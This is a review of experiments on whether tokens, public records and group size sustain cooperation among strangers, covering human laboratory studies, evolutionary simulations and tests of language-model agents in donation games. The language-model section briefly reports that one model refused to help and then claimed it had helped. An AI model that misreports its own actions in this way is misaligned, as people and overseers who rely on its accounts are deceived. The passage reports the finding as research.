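Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and trust among strangers*, tested how help changes as a group of strangers grows. Their subjects were 448 students at Purdue University. Each played in one session of about two and a half hours, and they earned $27 on average. The payoffs were those that Camera and Gioffrè later used in their contagion examples, where a favour takes 6 points from the provider and gives the client 12. Roles were random in every round. After three guaranteed rounds, the game continued with probability 0.93 after each round, so a subject could always expect about 13 more.

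Groups had 2, 4, 8 or 32 members, and new random pairs formed in every round. Each subject played four games in groups of one size and then a fifth in a group of 32. Nobody learned who their partner was, but after each round everyone saw what share of the group's providers had helped, so a refusal was as visible in a group of 32 as in a pair. A favour was worth the same in groups of every size. With this feedback, everyone always helping was an equilibrium at every size, since δ was well above the 2/3 needed when everyone sees every refusal.

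In half of the sessions, subjects also had tokens. Each client in the first round received two, an average of one per person. Tokens could not be exchanged for points or dollars, and they vanished at the end of the game. A client with a token could keep it, give it away or offer it on condition of being helped. A provider could refuse, help for nothing or help only in return for a token. Both chose at the same time.

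The table shows how often providers helped. The last column counts only the meetings in which the client had a token.

| Group size | Chance of meeting the same partner next round | Help without tokens | Help with tokens, if the client had one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 33% | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 14% | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Without tokens, the rate of help fell steadily as groups grew, although the theory did not imply that it would. With tokens, the rate did not differ significantly between group sizes. Tokens raised the rate from 28.5% to 51.7% in groups of 32 and lowered it from 70.7% to 54.0% in pairs.

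Tokens lowered cooperation in pairs because they displaced voluntary help. Camera and colleagues found that 45.6% of providers helped in sessions without tokens, averaged over the four group sizes. In sessions with tokens, when the client had one, 50.4% of providers helped in return for it and 44.0% refused, so fewer than 6% helped for nothing. When the client had no token, 13.9% helped, less than a third of the rate in sessions without tokens, although providers faced the same choice in both cases.

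The last column of the table therefore overstates the benefit of tokens. In groups of four, the client had no token in 39.5% of meetings. If 13.9% of providers helped in those meetings, the overall rate of help was about 38%, well below the 49.1% in groups of four without tokens. If clients lacked a token equally often in larger groups, the overall rate was about 35% in groups of eight, the same as without tokens, and about 37% in groups of 32. On this rough estimate, tokens still raised the rate of help in the largest groups, but by about eight percentage points instead of 23.

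### Why help declined

Camera and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Direct reciprocity gets harder, because a subject in a group of 32 rarely meets the same partner twice in a row. Larger groups are also more likely to include people who behave differently from others, and a norm of punishing refusals works only if nearly everyone follows it.

The second reason is the basis of their evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. When people's behaviour varies, cooperation collapses in the model without tokens, but trading help for tokens is evolutionarily stable, meaning other strategies cannot displace it.

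As with Sugaya and Wolitzky's bad types, a single person who won't follow the norm can end help for a whole group. If each person has a 10% chance of being such a person, and any refusal makes everyone stop helping permanently, help has an 81% chance of lasting in a pair, 66% in a group of four, 43% in a group of eight and 3% in a group of 32. With tokens, two people who want to trade can do so whatever the other 30 do.

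Actual help in groups of 32 was far above 3%, so subjects did not punish as harshly as this norm prescribes. Cooperation also does not always decline with group size. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) point out in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, a review of their own experiments, that studies in which people pay into a common pot generally report more cooperation in larger groups. They suggest this is partly because a contribution to the pot usually benefits more people in a larger group, whereas a favour in the helping game always benefits one person.

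### What subjects used the tokens for

*The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange* (Camera and Casari, 2014) reports an experiment in which 80 students at Purdue and the University of Iowa played in groups of four with the same payoffs and δ. They saw only what happened in their own meetings, so they could punish a refusal only through contagion. Full help was still an equilibrium, because δ met the minimum of 0.81 that contagion requires here.

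Without tokens, providers helped in 48.2% of meetings. Only 4% of groups had help in every meeting, and only 2% had none. Subjects did punish refusals. Once they had seen one, their probability of helping dropped by about 41 percentage points and stayed low. So people do behave as the contagion strategy describes, but in these groups it did not deter the first refusal.

With four tokens per group, the overall help rate was 46.8%, which is not statistically different from the rate without tokens. Providers helped 61.4% of the time when a token could change hands and 12.5% of the time when it could not, either because the client had none or because the provider already held the maximum of two. Tokens mainly changed who got help. Subjects who helped in fewer than 40% of their turns as provider earned less than similar subjects did without tokens, and those who helped more often earned more.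 Tokens also made providers more willing to help in the first round of each game, when 71% helped, compared with 51% without tokens.

Camera and Casari conclude that subjects cared about the favours a token would buy and not about what it revealed about its holder. A client with a token has probably helped somebody, so providers who wanted to reward past help would have favoured token holders even when they could not take the token themselves. Providers who already held two tokens, and so could not take another, helped token holders only slightly more often than other clients (15.0% against 11.7%).

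The theory of thresholds predicts that, for random pairs in a large population with one token per agent and b/c = 2, agents will stop working at two tokens if δ is between 0.908 and 0.953. This experiment met these conditions, with δ = 0.93, except that its population was not large. The main sessions could not test the prediction because the rules limited subjects to two tokens. Camera and Casari ran a further session without the limit, and only 6.4% of subjects chose to hold more than two.

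The distribution of tokens was also close to the theoretical prediction. Subjects held no tokens 31.5% of the time, one token 37.1% of the time and two tokens 31.5% of the time, compared with predictions of 32.1%, 35.7% and 32.1%.

Individual choices fit the theory less neatly. An agent with a threshold of two should work just as readily with one token as with none. When a token could change hands, providers who had none helped 69.8% of the time, and providers who had one helped 49.0%. People evidently value a second token less than the first, as in the theory, but they become gradually less willing to help as they gain tokens, or stop at different points, instead of all stopping at two.

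### Too many tokens

The theory predicts a monetary crash when there are so many tokens that nobody wants another. Bigoni and colleagues tested this with 48 Purdue students in groups of eight. Everyone alternated between provider and client, so a provider could always spend a newly earned token in the next round. A refusal left the client 16 points worse off and the provider 6 points better off, so b/c was about 2.67. Each game had 20 guaranteed rounds and then continued with probability 0.75.

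Four tokens, one for each first-round client, are ideal here because every client then has a token and every provider needs one, so every meeting can lead to help. Full help then requires a δ of at least c/b, or 0.375. Bigoni and colleagues instead gave every subject five tokens, or 40 per group. Subjects could then pay for all the favours they wanted over the next ten rounds without helping anyone. Trading is an equilibrium in that case only if δ is at least about 0.79, and the experiment's δ was 0.75.

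| Tokens per group of eight | Help in the last game | Meetings with token trade, where it was possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.1% | – |
| 4 | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| 40 | 14.6% | 13.7% |

The system crashed, as predicted, and left the subjects far worse off than if they had never had tokens. They could have ignored the tokens and helped one another, as subjects without tokens did, but they didn't. Tokens had again displaced voluntary help, this time without replacing it. A designer who issues too many tokens may therefore lose voluntary help as well as trade, although this result rests on two sessions, and the figure of 0.79 applies to one particular trading rule.

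### Gifts or money

In John Duffy and Daniela Puzzello's *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange* (2014), subjects met in pairs and then traded in a central market. They could again have relied on gifts, and some gift-giving equilibria would have made them better off than the monetary equilibrium. They still used money, and groups with money did better than groups without it.

This result is shaky, because Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2016 when they repeated a set of published laboratory experiments in economics. It was the main evidence from outside Camera's group that money raises total welfare in such games. Since Camera and Casari found no overall gain in groups of four either, the safest conclusion is that people readily adopt tokens, but whether they gain from them depends on the size of the group and on how often clients run out of tokens.

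### Choosing between partners and strangers

If tokens matter most in large groups, they should also affect whether people want to join one. In *Partners or Strangers?*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2019) let 384 students choose between a fixed pair and a large group. A provider always gave up 6 units to help. The client gained 12 units in a pair and 15 in a large group, with the larger gain representing the greater variety of trade in a wider market. The roles alternated, and a game had at least 16 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75.

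Each session had 24 subjects. They first played four games, alternating between fixed pairs and groups of 12, so that they knew both. Then the majority decided whether everyone would play the fifth game in pairs or in groups of 12, and the sixth in pairs or in one group of 24. Eight of the 16 sessions had tokens.

Compared with no help, full help would add 3 units per person per round in pairs and 4.5 in a large group. Strangers are therefore better off than partners if they help more than two-thirds as often. Subjects without tokens in the 2013 experiment would have fallen well short of that, since groups of eight helped 48% as often as pairs and groups of 32 helped 40% as often.

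Subjects seem to have understood this. Without tokens, they were reluctant to play in large groups, and when they did, cooperation collapsed and they created far less surplus than pairs did. The American Economic Association's summary of the study describes people who stayed with a trusted partner even though the payoff was lower. Large groups did well only where a stable system of trading tokens emerged.

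That last finding is partly a correlation, because subjects themselves determined how widely tokens were used. The experimenters decided which sessions had tokens, so the comparison between sessions with and without them is stronger evidence. Subjects also had no say in who joined their group. In many other experiments where people choose their group, cooperators can seek out one another, which makes it hard to tell whether the group's size or its members made the difference.

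### Tokens against records

In theory, a public record can do anything that money can. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Money is more than memory*, tested this on groups of eight, with the same alternating roles and payoffs as the crash experiment. They recruited 456 students at Purdue and Chapman University. Some groups had four tokens, and others had a record that gave each subject a numerical balance. The balance rose by one for every favour given, fell by one for every favour received, and could go below zero. Partners could see only whether it was positive.

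Subjects could have copied token trade exactly by treating the balances as tokens. This should have been easier than using real tokens, because only the provider had to act and the computer updated the balances.

The table gives the share of meetings with help in the last of five games. Experienced subjects had taken part in an earlier session of the same kind.

| | New subjects | Experienced subjects |
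| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 47% | 28.8% |
| Record only | 60% | 55.4% |
| Tokens only | 72% | 94.6% |
| Tokens and record | 62% | 85.8% |

Tokens and the record of balances each worked better than having neither. Tokens worked better than the record, and the gap widened with experience, though the figures for experienced subjects are less certain because each comes from a single session of 24 people. When subjects had both systems, they traded tokens and ignored the balances.

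The record failed because subjects didn't use it to refuse anyone. In the groups with tokens, a provider earned nothing by helping a client who had none, but with the record, a provider gained a point for helping any client, whatever the client's balance. Providers therefore helped clients with large debts, and subjects who seldom helped earned the most. In the token groups, subjects who seldom helped earned the least, and only 8% of subjects behaved that way. Image scoring has a similar flaw, since an agent lowers its own score by punishing a refuser.

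To test this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues ran another version in which a client without a token could create one on the spot. Help fell below the level reached with the record. So tokens seem to work because clients can run out of them, although in the token models meetings are wasted when clients do run out.

They also model why refusers must be able to run out. In the model, a share p of providers help clients who have nothing to offer.

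1. A provider who refuses saves c now and comes to the next round as a client without a token.
2. That client still gets help with probability p, so the refusal costs only (1−p)b one round later, not the whole of b.
3. Refusing therefore doesn't pay if δ(1−p)b ≥ c, which means that δ must be at least 0.375/(1−p).

An estimated 22% of subjects in the token groups were altruists who helped even clients with nothing to offer. With the record, 45% helped such clients, because this share also included people who helped anyone as long as their own balance went up. Given these shares, the required δ is 0.48 with tokens and 0.68 with the record.

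Both estimates of p are below 0.75, so by these estimates refusing was not profitable even with the record, and the model explains only why the temptation to refuse was greater. The estimates are also probably too high, because the test counted people as unconditional helpers unless their choices ruled it out.

The experiment doesn't show that tokens beat every kind of record, because its balances didn't show whether a refused client deserved the refusal, which the theory of standing relies on. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective records in earlier experiments included such information. They left it out because monetary theory doesn't require it, and they hid exact balances so that subjects could not recognise one another.

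Fuller records have raised cooperation in some experiments but not in others. In a 2009 experiment by Camera and Casari, groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners. Cooperation was 81.5% when subjects could see who their partner was and what that person had done, and about 59% when they could not. In their 2017 experiment, subjects had to pay for information. Without that option, 48.2% of providers helped. The share was 37.5% when providers could buy a client's record, and 49.4% when clients could pay to publish what their provider had done. People benefit from good records but may not pay to maintain them, which is itself a collective problem.

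### How far the results carry

The subjects in all these experiments were American undergraduates, who have used money all their lives. They might have traded tokens out of habit, not because tokens solved a problem. Bigoni and colleagues concede that the obvious check would be an experiment in small-scale societies, and they have several answers short of that:

- The instructions never mentioned money or trade. Subjects were "red" or "blue", and the tokens were "tickets".
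- Subjects could also use tokens in ways that no money works, for instance by giving one to a provider as a mark of having refused. They almost never did.
- In the first game of the 2020 experiment, groups with tokens helped less than groups without them, by about 15 percentage points after allowing for individual differences. Trade spread only as subjects gained experience.
- When there were too many tokens for trade to be an equilibrium, trade died out over the session.

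The last two points are persuasive, because a habit should appear from the start and not depend on the token supply. Still, a menu that offers "help in return for a ticket" suggests trade. Familiarity with money could also have helped subjects learn faster, even if it did not determine what they learned.

The stakes were small. In Camera and Casari's experiment with tokens, a favour cost the provider 15 cents and gave the client 30 cents, and in the comparison of tokens with records the amounts were 18 and 48 cents. Many people would get more than 15 cents' worth of pleasure from helping a stranger. The share of altruists might therefore be much lower if each favour took an evening's work. The small stakes probably raised voluntary help, which would make the tokens look less useful than they would be at higher stakes.

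People with more to lose do not necessarily cooperate more steadily. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, spent five years following borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans as a group. If the group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. One member's default therefore hurt everyone, much as a single refusal does under contagion, except that here the lender carried out the punishment. Cooperation declined anyway. Sabin and colleagues trace much of the long-term decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied systematically over time, which the equilibrium models leave out. However, the borrowers did not use tokens or play a helping game.

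Experiments also represent δ imperfectly. In the comparison of tokens with records, the first 20 rounds were certain, and only then did the game continue with probability 0.75. Bigoni and colleagues analysed only those 20 rounds, when the next round was almost always certain, so subjects had more reason to build up goodwill or tokens than δ = 0.75 implies. The certain rounds did give everyone similar experience and keep the games to a similar length. In Camera and Casari's experiment, the random draw began after the first round, which is closer to the models.

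None of these experiments directly tested the main prediction of the token models, that people will work for a token only if δ and b/c are high enough. A direct test would hold the group, the token supply and the rules fixed, lower δ or b/c until the condition failed, and see whether trade stopped. The experiment with 40 tokens comes closest, but it kept δ fixed and raised the threshold above it by changing the token supply. The study of partners and strangers varied b/c, but only together with group size.

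Across the series of experiments, δ ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, and full help raised total payoffs by 38% to 150%. Bigoni and colleagues report that none of these variations made a qualitative difference to cooperation among strangers. This suggests their results are robust, but it provides little evidence about the thresholds, because full help was an equilibrium in every design. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data on the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more common where an equilibrium can support it. For tokens, the evidence on δ and b/c remains indirect.

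## Simulated populations and language-model agents

A laboratory session can test only a few values of b/c and of the token supply, and its subjects bring their own habits with money. A computer simulation can test hundreds of combinations, with agents that follow their programmed rules exactly.

### A contest between five rules

Ferraciolli, Renzini and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil's Dung?*, simulated 500 agents who meet at random, split equally among five rules:

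- Money users help a partner who has a token and take the token in return.
- Direct reciprocators help anyone who has not refused them. They forgive a refuser after refusing it once in return.
- Indirect reciprocators help partners whose image score, which starts at 1, is above zero.
- Unconditional helpers help everyone.
- Defectors help no one.

In every round, each agent decides whether to help one randomly drawn partner. After each round, one of the 500 agents may switch to another rule, with a chance proportional to how well that rule did in that round. A run lasts 30,000 rounds, so each agent gets about 60 chances to switch. Ferraciolli and colleagues tried nine values of b/c from 1.25 to 100 and thirteen token supplies from 0.25 to 500 per agent, and ran each of the 117 combinations 100 times.

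Money users took over across a wide range of both numbers, even when only one agent in four started with a token. In runs without money users, reciprocators prevailed only when b/c was high enough.

Money users win because they are the only agents who ask for tokens. Each time a money user helps a defector or a reciprocator, it receives a token that never goes back. Eventually the money users hold nearly all the tokens and help only one another. This shuts out unconditional helpers as well as defectors, which Nowak and Sigmund's image scorers could not do. When Ferraciolli and colleagues turned half of an established population of money users into defectors, the rate of help soon recovered.

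Reciprocators do badly because they are slow to stop helping money users that no longer help them. At first, money users help any reciprocator who has a token, and so earn good image scores. Once the reciprocators run out of tokens, money users refuse them but still receive their help. A money user that has helped ten times has a score of 11, so indirect reciprocators would keep helping it through its next ten refusals. Its score falls even more slowly because it still helps other money users. Direct reciprocators rarely punish in a population this large, since each agent is matched with any particular partner about once in 500 rounds.

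The fewer tokens there are, the sooner this happens. With a quarter of a token per agent, three reciprocators in four start with nothing to offer. Money users don't need to exploit reciprocators to win, though, because they also won in runs without reciprocators.

The comparison put records at some disadvantage, because the indirect reciprocators used image scoring and no agent used standing, which fixes image scoring's main flaw. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether tokens work better than good records.

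### Selection without foresight

In the earlier models, an agent works for a token if the favour it will buy is worth the wait. The simulated agents never look ahead, and a rule spreads if the agents who follow it have just done well. When one money user does a favour for another, the cost and the benefit count towards the same rule in the same round, so the delay before the token is spent doesn't matter. Each favour between money users gains them b − c in total, while a defector without tokens gains nothing, so selection favours money whenever b exceeds c. For agents who look ahead, that condition is enough only when δ is close to 1. This difference is probably why simulated money users do well even when b is only slightly larger than c.

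In both approaches, a shortage of tokens limits help. Money users never stop earning, so every way of dividing the tokens among them is equally likely in the long run. With m tokens per agent, a share of about 1/(1 + m) have none, and help takes place in m/(1 + m) of meetings. That is 20% with a quarter of a token per agent, 50% with one and 67% with two. In the volunteer model with δ = 0.9 and b/c = 2, help took place in 88% of meetings with two tokens per agent. Agents there stop working once they hold three tokens, which spreads the tokens more evenly.

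In both, too many tokens also do harm, but for different reasons. Calculating agents stop working when the supply gets too high, above 2.12 tokens per agent in that volunteer model. Simulated money users behave like hoarders and accept tokens however many they hold. A glut hurts them by giving defectors tokens to spend. Among money users, a defector with ten tokens runs out after about ten rounds, when only ten of the 500 agents have had a chance to switch rules. With 500 tokens, it can keep spending for about 500 rounds, long enough for the average agent to have had one chance to copy it. The number of tokens the simulated economy can have before they do harm thus depends on how fast agents copy one another, which has no counterpart in the earlier models.

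A higher b/c raises the safe supply in both approaches, again for different reasons. Calculating agents will wait longer for a more valuable favour. In the simulation, a defector who still has tokens saves c, and this saving matters less when b is large. Ferraciolli and colleagues add 1 to every payoff before calculating the chances of switching. At b/c = 2, an agent that receives a favour without returning one scores 3, compared with 2 for one that also does a favour. At b/c = 100, the scores are 101 and 100, so defectors have almost no advantage. The two approaches may therefore agree on the effect of b/c as much because of the copying rule as because of economics.

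The simulation also starts with 100 money users, so it doesn't explain why anyone would be the first to accept a token. In *Score-Mediated Mutual Consent and Indirect Reciprocity*, Frean and Marsland (2023) asked which rules could spread when initially rare. In their model, agents have scores that change only if both partners agree, and they searched a very large set of possible agreements. The rules best at invading and resisting invasion raised one partner's score and lowered the other's, as a token payment does.

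The most successful rule also let two agents without money create new score when they met. Frean and Marsland note that agents would need some central oversight to carry out this rule, and that rules closer to ordinary money are the most successful if the total score must stay constant.

### Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers can describe a helping game to it, ask for a decision, and then tell it the outcome. Its training text includes both game theory and many accounts of human kindness, so its choices are hard to predict.

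*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Twelve copies of one model played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient and never meeting the same partner twice. A donor could give up any part of its holdings, and the recipient got twice that amount. Donors saw what the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, what its partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. After each game, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

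Over ten generations, donations grew among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed on average among copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and shrank among copies of GPT-4o. But Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its holdings, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity to succeed, but five runs are too few to determine that level. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the pattern. Showing donors only one round of history weakened cooperation.

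### Varying the discount factor

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the theory. Nine copies of a model played a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. Each agent met the other eight once, alternating between donor and recipient. In some games, only the two partners knew what the donor had done. In others, the recipient posted a public message about it, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors could read every message.

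The prompt stated the discount factor, δ. With alternating roles and public information, help is an equilibrium if δ ≥ c/b, which is 0.2 here. Zhu and colleagues tested one value below this threshold, 0.1, and two above it, 0.5 and 0.99. They also ran games whose length the agents knew, where backward unravelling rules out help at any δ.

The table gives the share of donors who helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the last four models as reasoning models, which are stronger at working through a problem before answering.

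| Model | No messages, δ = 0.99 | Messages, δ = 0.1 | Messages, δ = 0.5 | Messages, δ = 0.99 | Messages, known end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
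| o4-mini | 0% | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |

DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini follow the theory closely. They start helping between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, consistent with the threshold of 0.2. GPT-4o Mini nearly always helps when there are messages, even where it can't gain from helping. Results for the weaker models vary widely between runs. Qwen's 69% average, for example, has a standard error of 24 points.

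In the games without messages, refusal is less clearly the right answer than Zhu and colleagues suggest. They argue that universal refusal is the only equilibrium in these games, but they overlook punishment that spreads from partner to partner. None of the reasoning models tried this kind of punishment.

The "infinite" games also stopped after 36 rounds, and δ was only a number in the prompt, so a model that responds to δ is responding to a description of the future rather than to a future it actually faces.

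### A puzzle about longer games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of δ in *CoopEval*. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on four games, among them the prisoner's dilemma, and told the models to maximise their own points. In a single round, the models nearly always defected, except the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

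Tewolde and colleagues scored each arrangement from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates fully. Their games continued with probability 0.8 after each round, and players saw up to three rounds of history.

| Arrangement | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Single round | 0.07 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| New partners, record of the partner's own games | 0.32 |
| New partners, record that also covers earlier partners | 0.23 |
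| Contracts that set payments between players | 0.80 |

Changing partners cut cooperation by nearly half. The fuller record did slightly worse than the simple one, although in theory the extra information should help.

In further prisoner's dilemma tests with b/c = 2, Tewolde and colleagues set the continuation probability δ to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With new partners each round, the models cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner. A public record can support cooperation in this game at any δ above 0.5, so the theory gives no reason for cooperation to vary across these values, least of all to fall as δ rises.

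The models' treatment of newcomers may explain this result. They cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had cooperated in the previous round, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. First rounds, when nobody has a history, make up about 30% of play at a continuation probability of 0.7 but only 10% at 0.9. Longer games also give a single defection more time to set off others, as in contagion. If this explanation is right, the result comes from the models' poor use of records, not from how they weigh the future. With a fixed partner, changing the continuation probability made little difference.

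Other models have responded to δ in opposite ways. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prisoner's dilemma tournaments between fixed partners, in which each game had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. As this chance rose, Gemini models became less forgiving and always defected at 75%, while OpenAI's models became more forgiving and always cooperated at 75%.

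### Calculation, training and wording

Some of the models' written reasoning includes calculations. At δ = 0.5, DeepSeek with thinking on put the value of helping at about 2 and the value of refusing at about −0.333. The first figure is correct, since each pair of meetings brings −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 and the whole stream is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.25) = 2. The second is what an agent would get if it refused once, never received help again and kept helping others. An agent with a ruined reputation would do better to stop helping and get 0, but that is still less than 2.

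In other cases the models reasoned poorly. In the same game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite justified a refusal by saying that nothing in the game could reward or punish it later, although the recipient was about to post a public message. When donors could also post their own account of what they had done, Qwen refused in every meeting. In one case it argued that a first-round refusal would go unpunished because nobody had a record yet, and then claimed to have helped.

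The prompts account for part of the agreement with theory. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to pursue their own discounted payoff and, in the main runs, explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Without that explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on still always helped at δ = 0.99. The rate of helping fell from 73% to 46% for Kimi-K2 and from 94% to 58% for LLaMA 4 Maverick, but rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest models therefore did not need the explanation, but all the models were told to be selfish, so the results don't show how they would treat strangers if the prompt left their aims open.

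Training on human text probably matters too. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that its simplicity or its frequent appearance in the training text may be the reason. A model that knows the textbook answer can give it without working it out. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which a game of contributing to a common pot was called either "Teamwork" or "Taxation". The name, which a player who only calculated would ignore, shifted the models' contributions in the same direction as it shifts people's, and possibly by more.

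*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These rates would contradict the theory if the models had known which round was last, but the prompt gave no information about when the game would end, so conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium.

### Tokens between language models

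Hardly any studies appear to have given language models tokens to trade for favours. The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment come closest. Players proposed payments that depended on what each of them did, voted on the proposals and then chose whether to accept the winning one. Contracts did better than any other arrangement in the experiment. But the payments were in points, which the models were already trying to maximise, and the game enforced them automatically. Players therefore didn't have to consider whether a stranger would later accept the payment, as an agent earning a token must.

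The predictions about thresholds, token supply and monetary crashes therefore remain untested on these models. Testing them would also help distinguish calculation from recall, because the number of tokens worth holding depends jointly on δ, b/c and the token supply, and the answer for a particular combination is unlikely to be in a model's training data.
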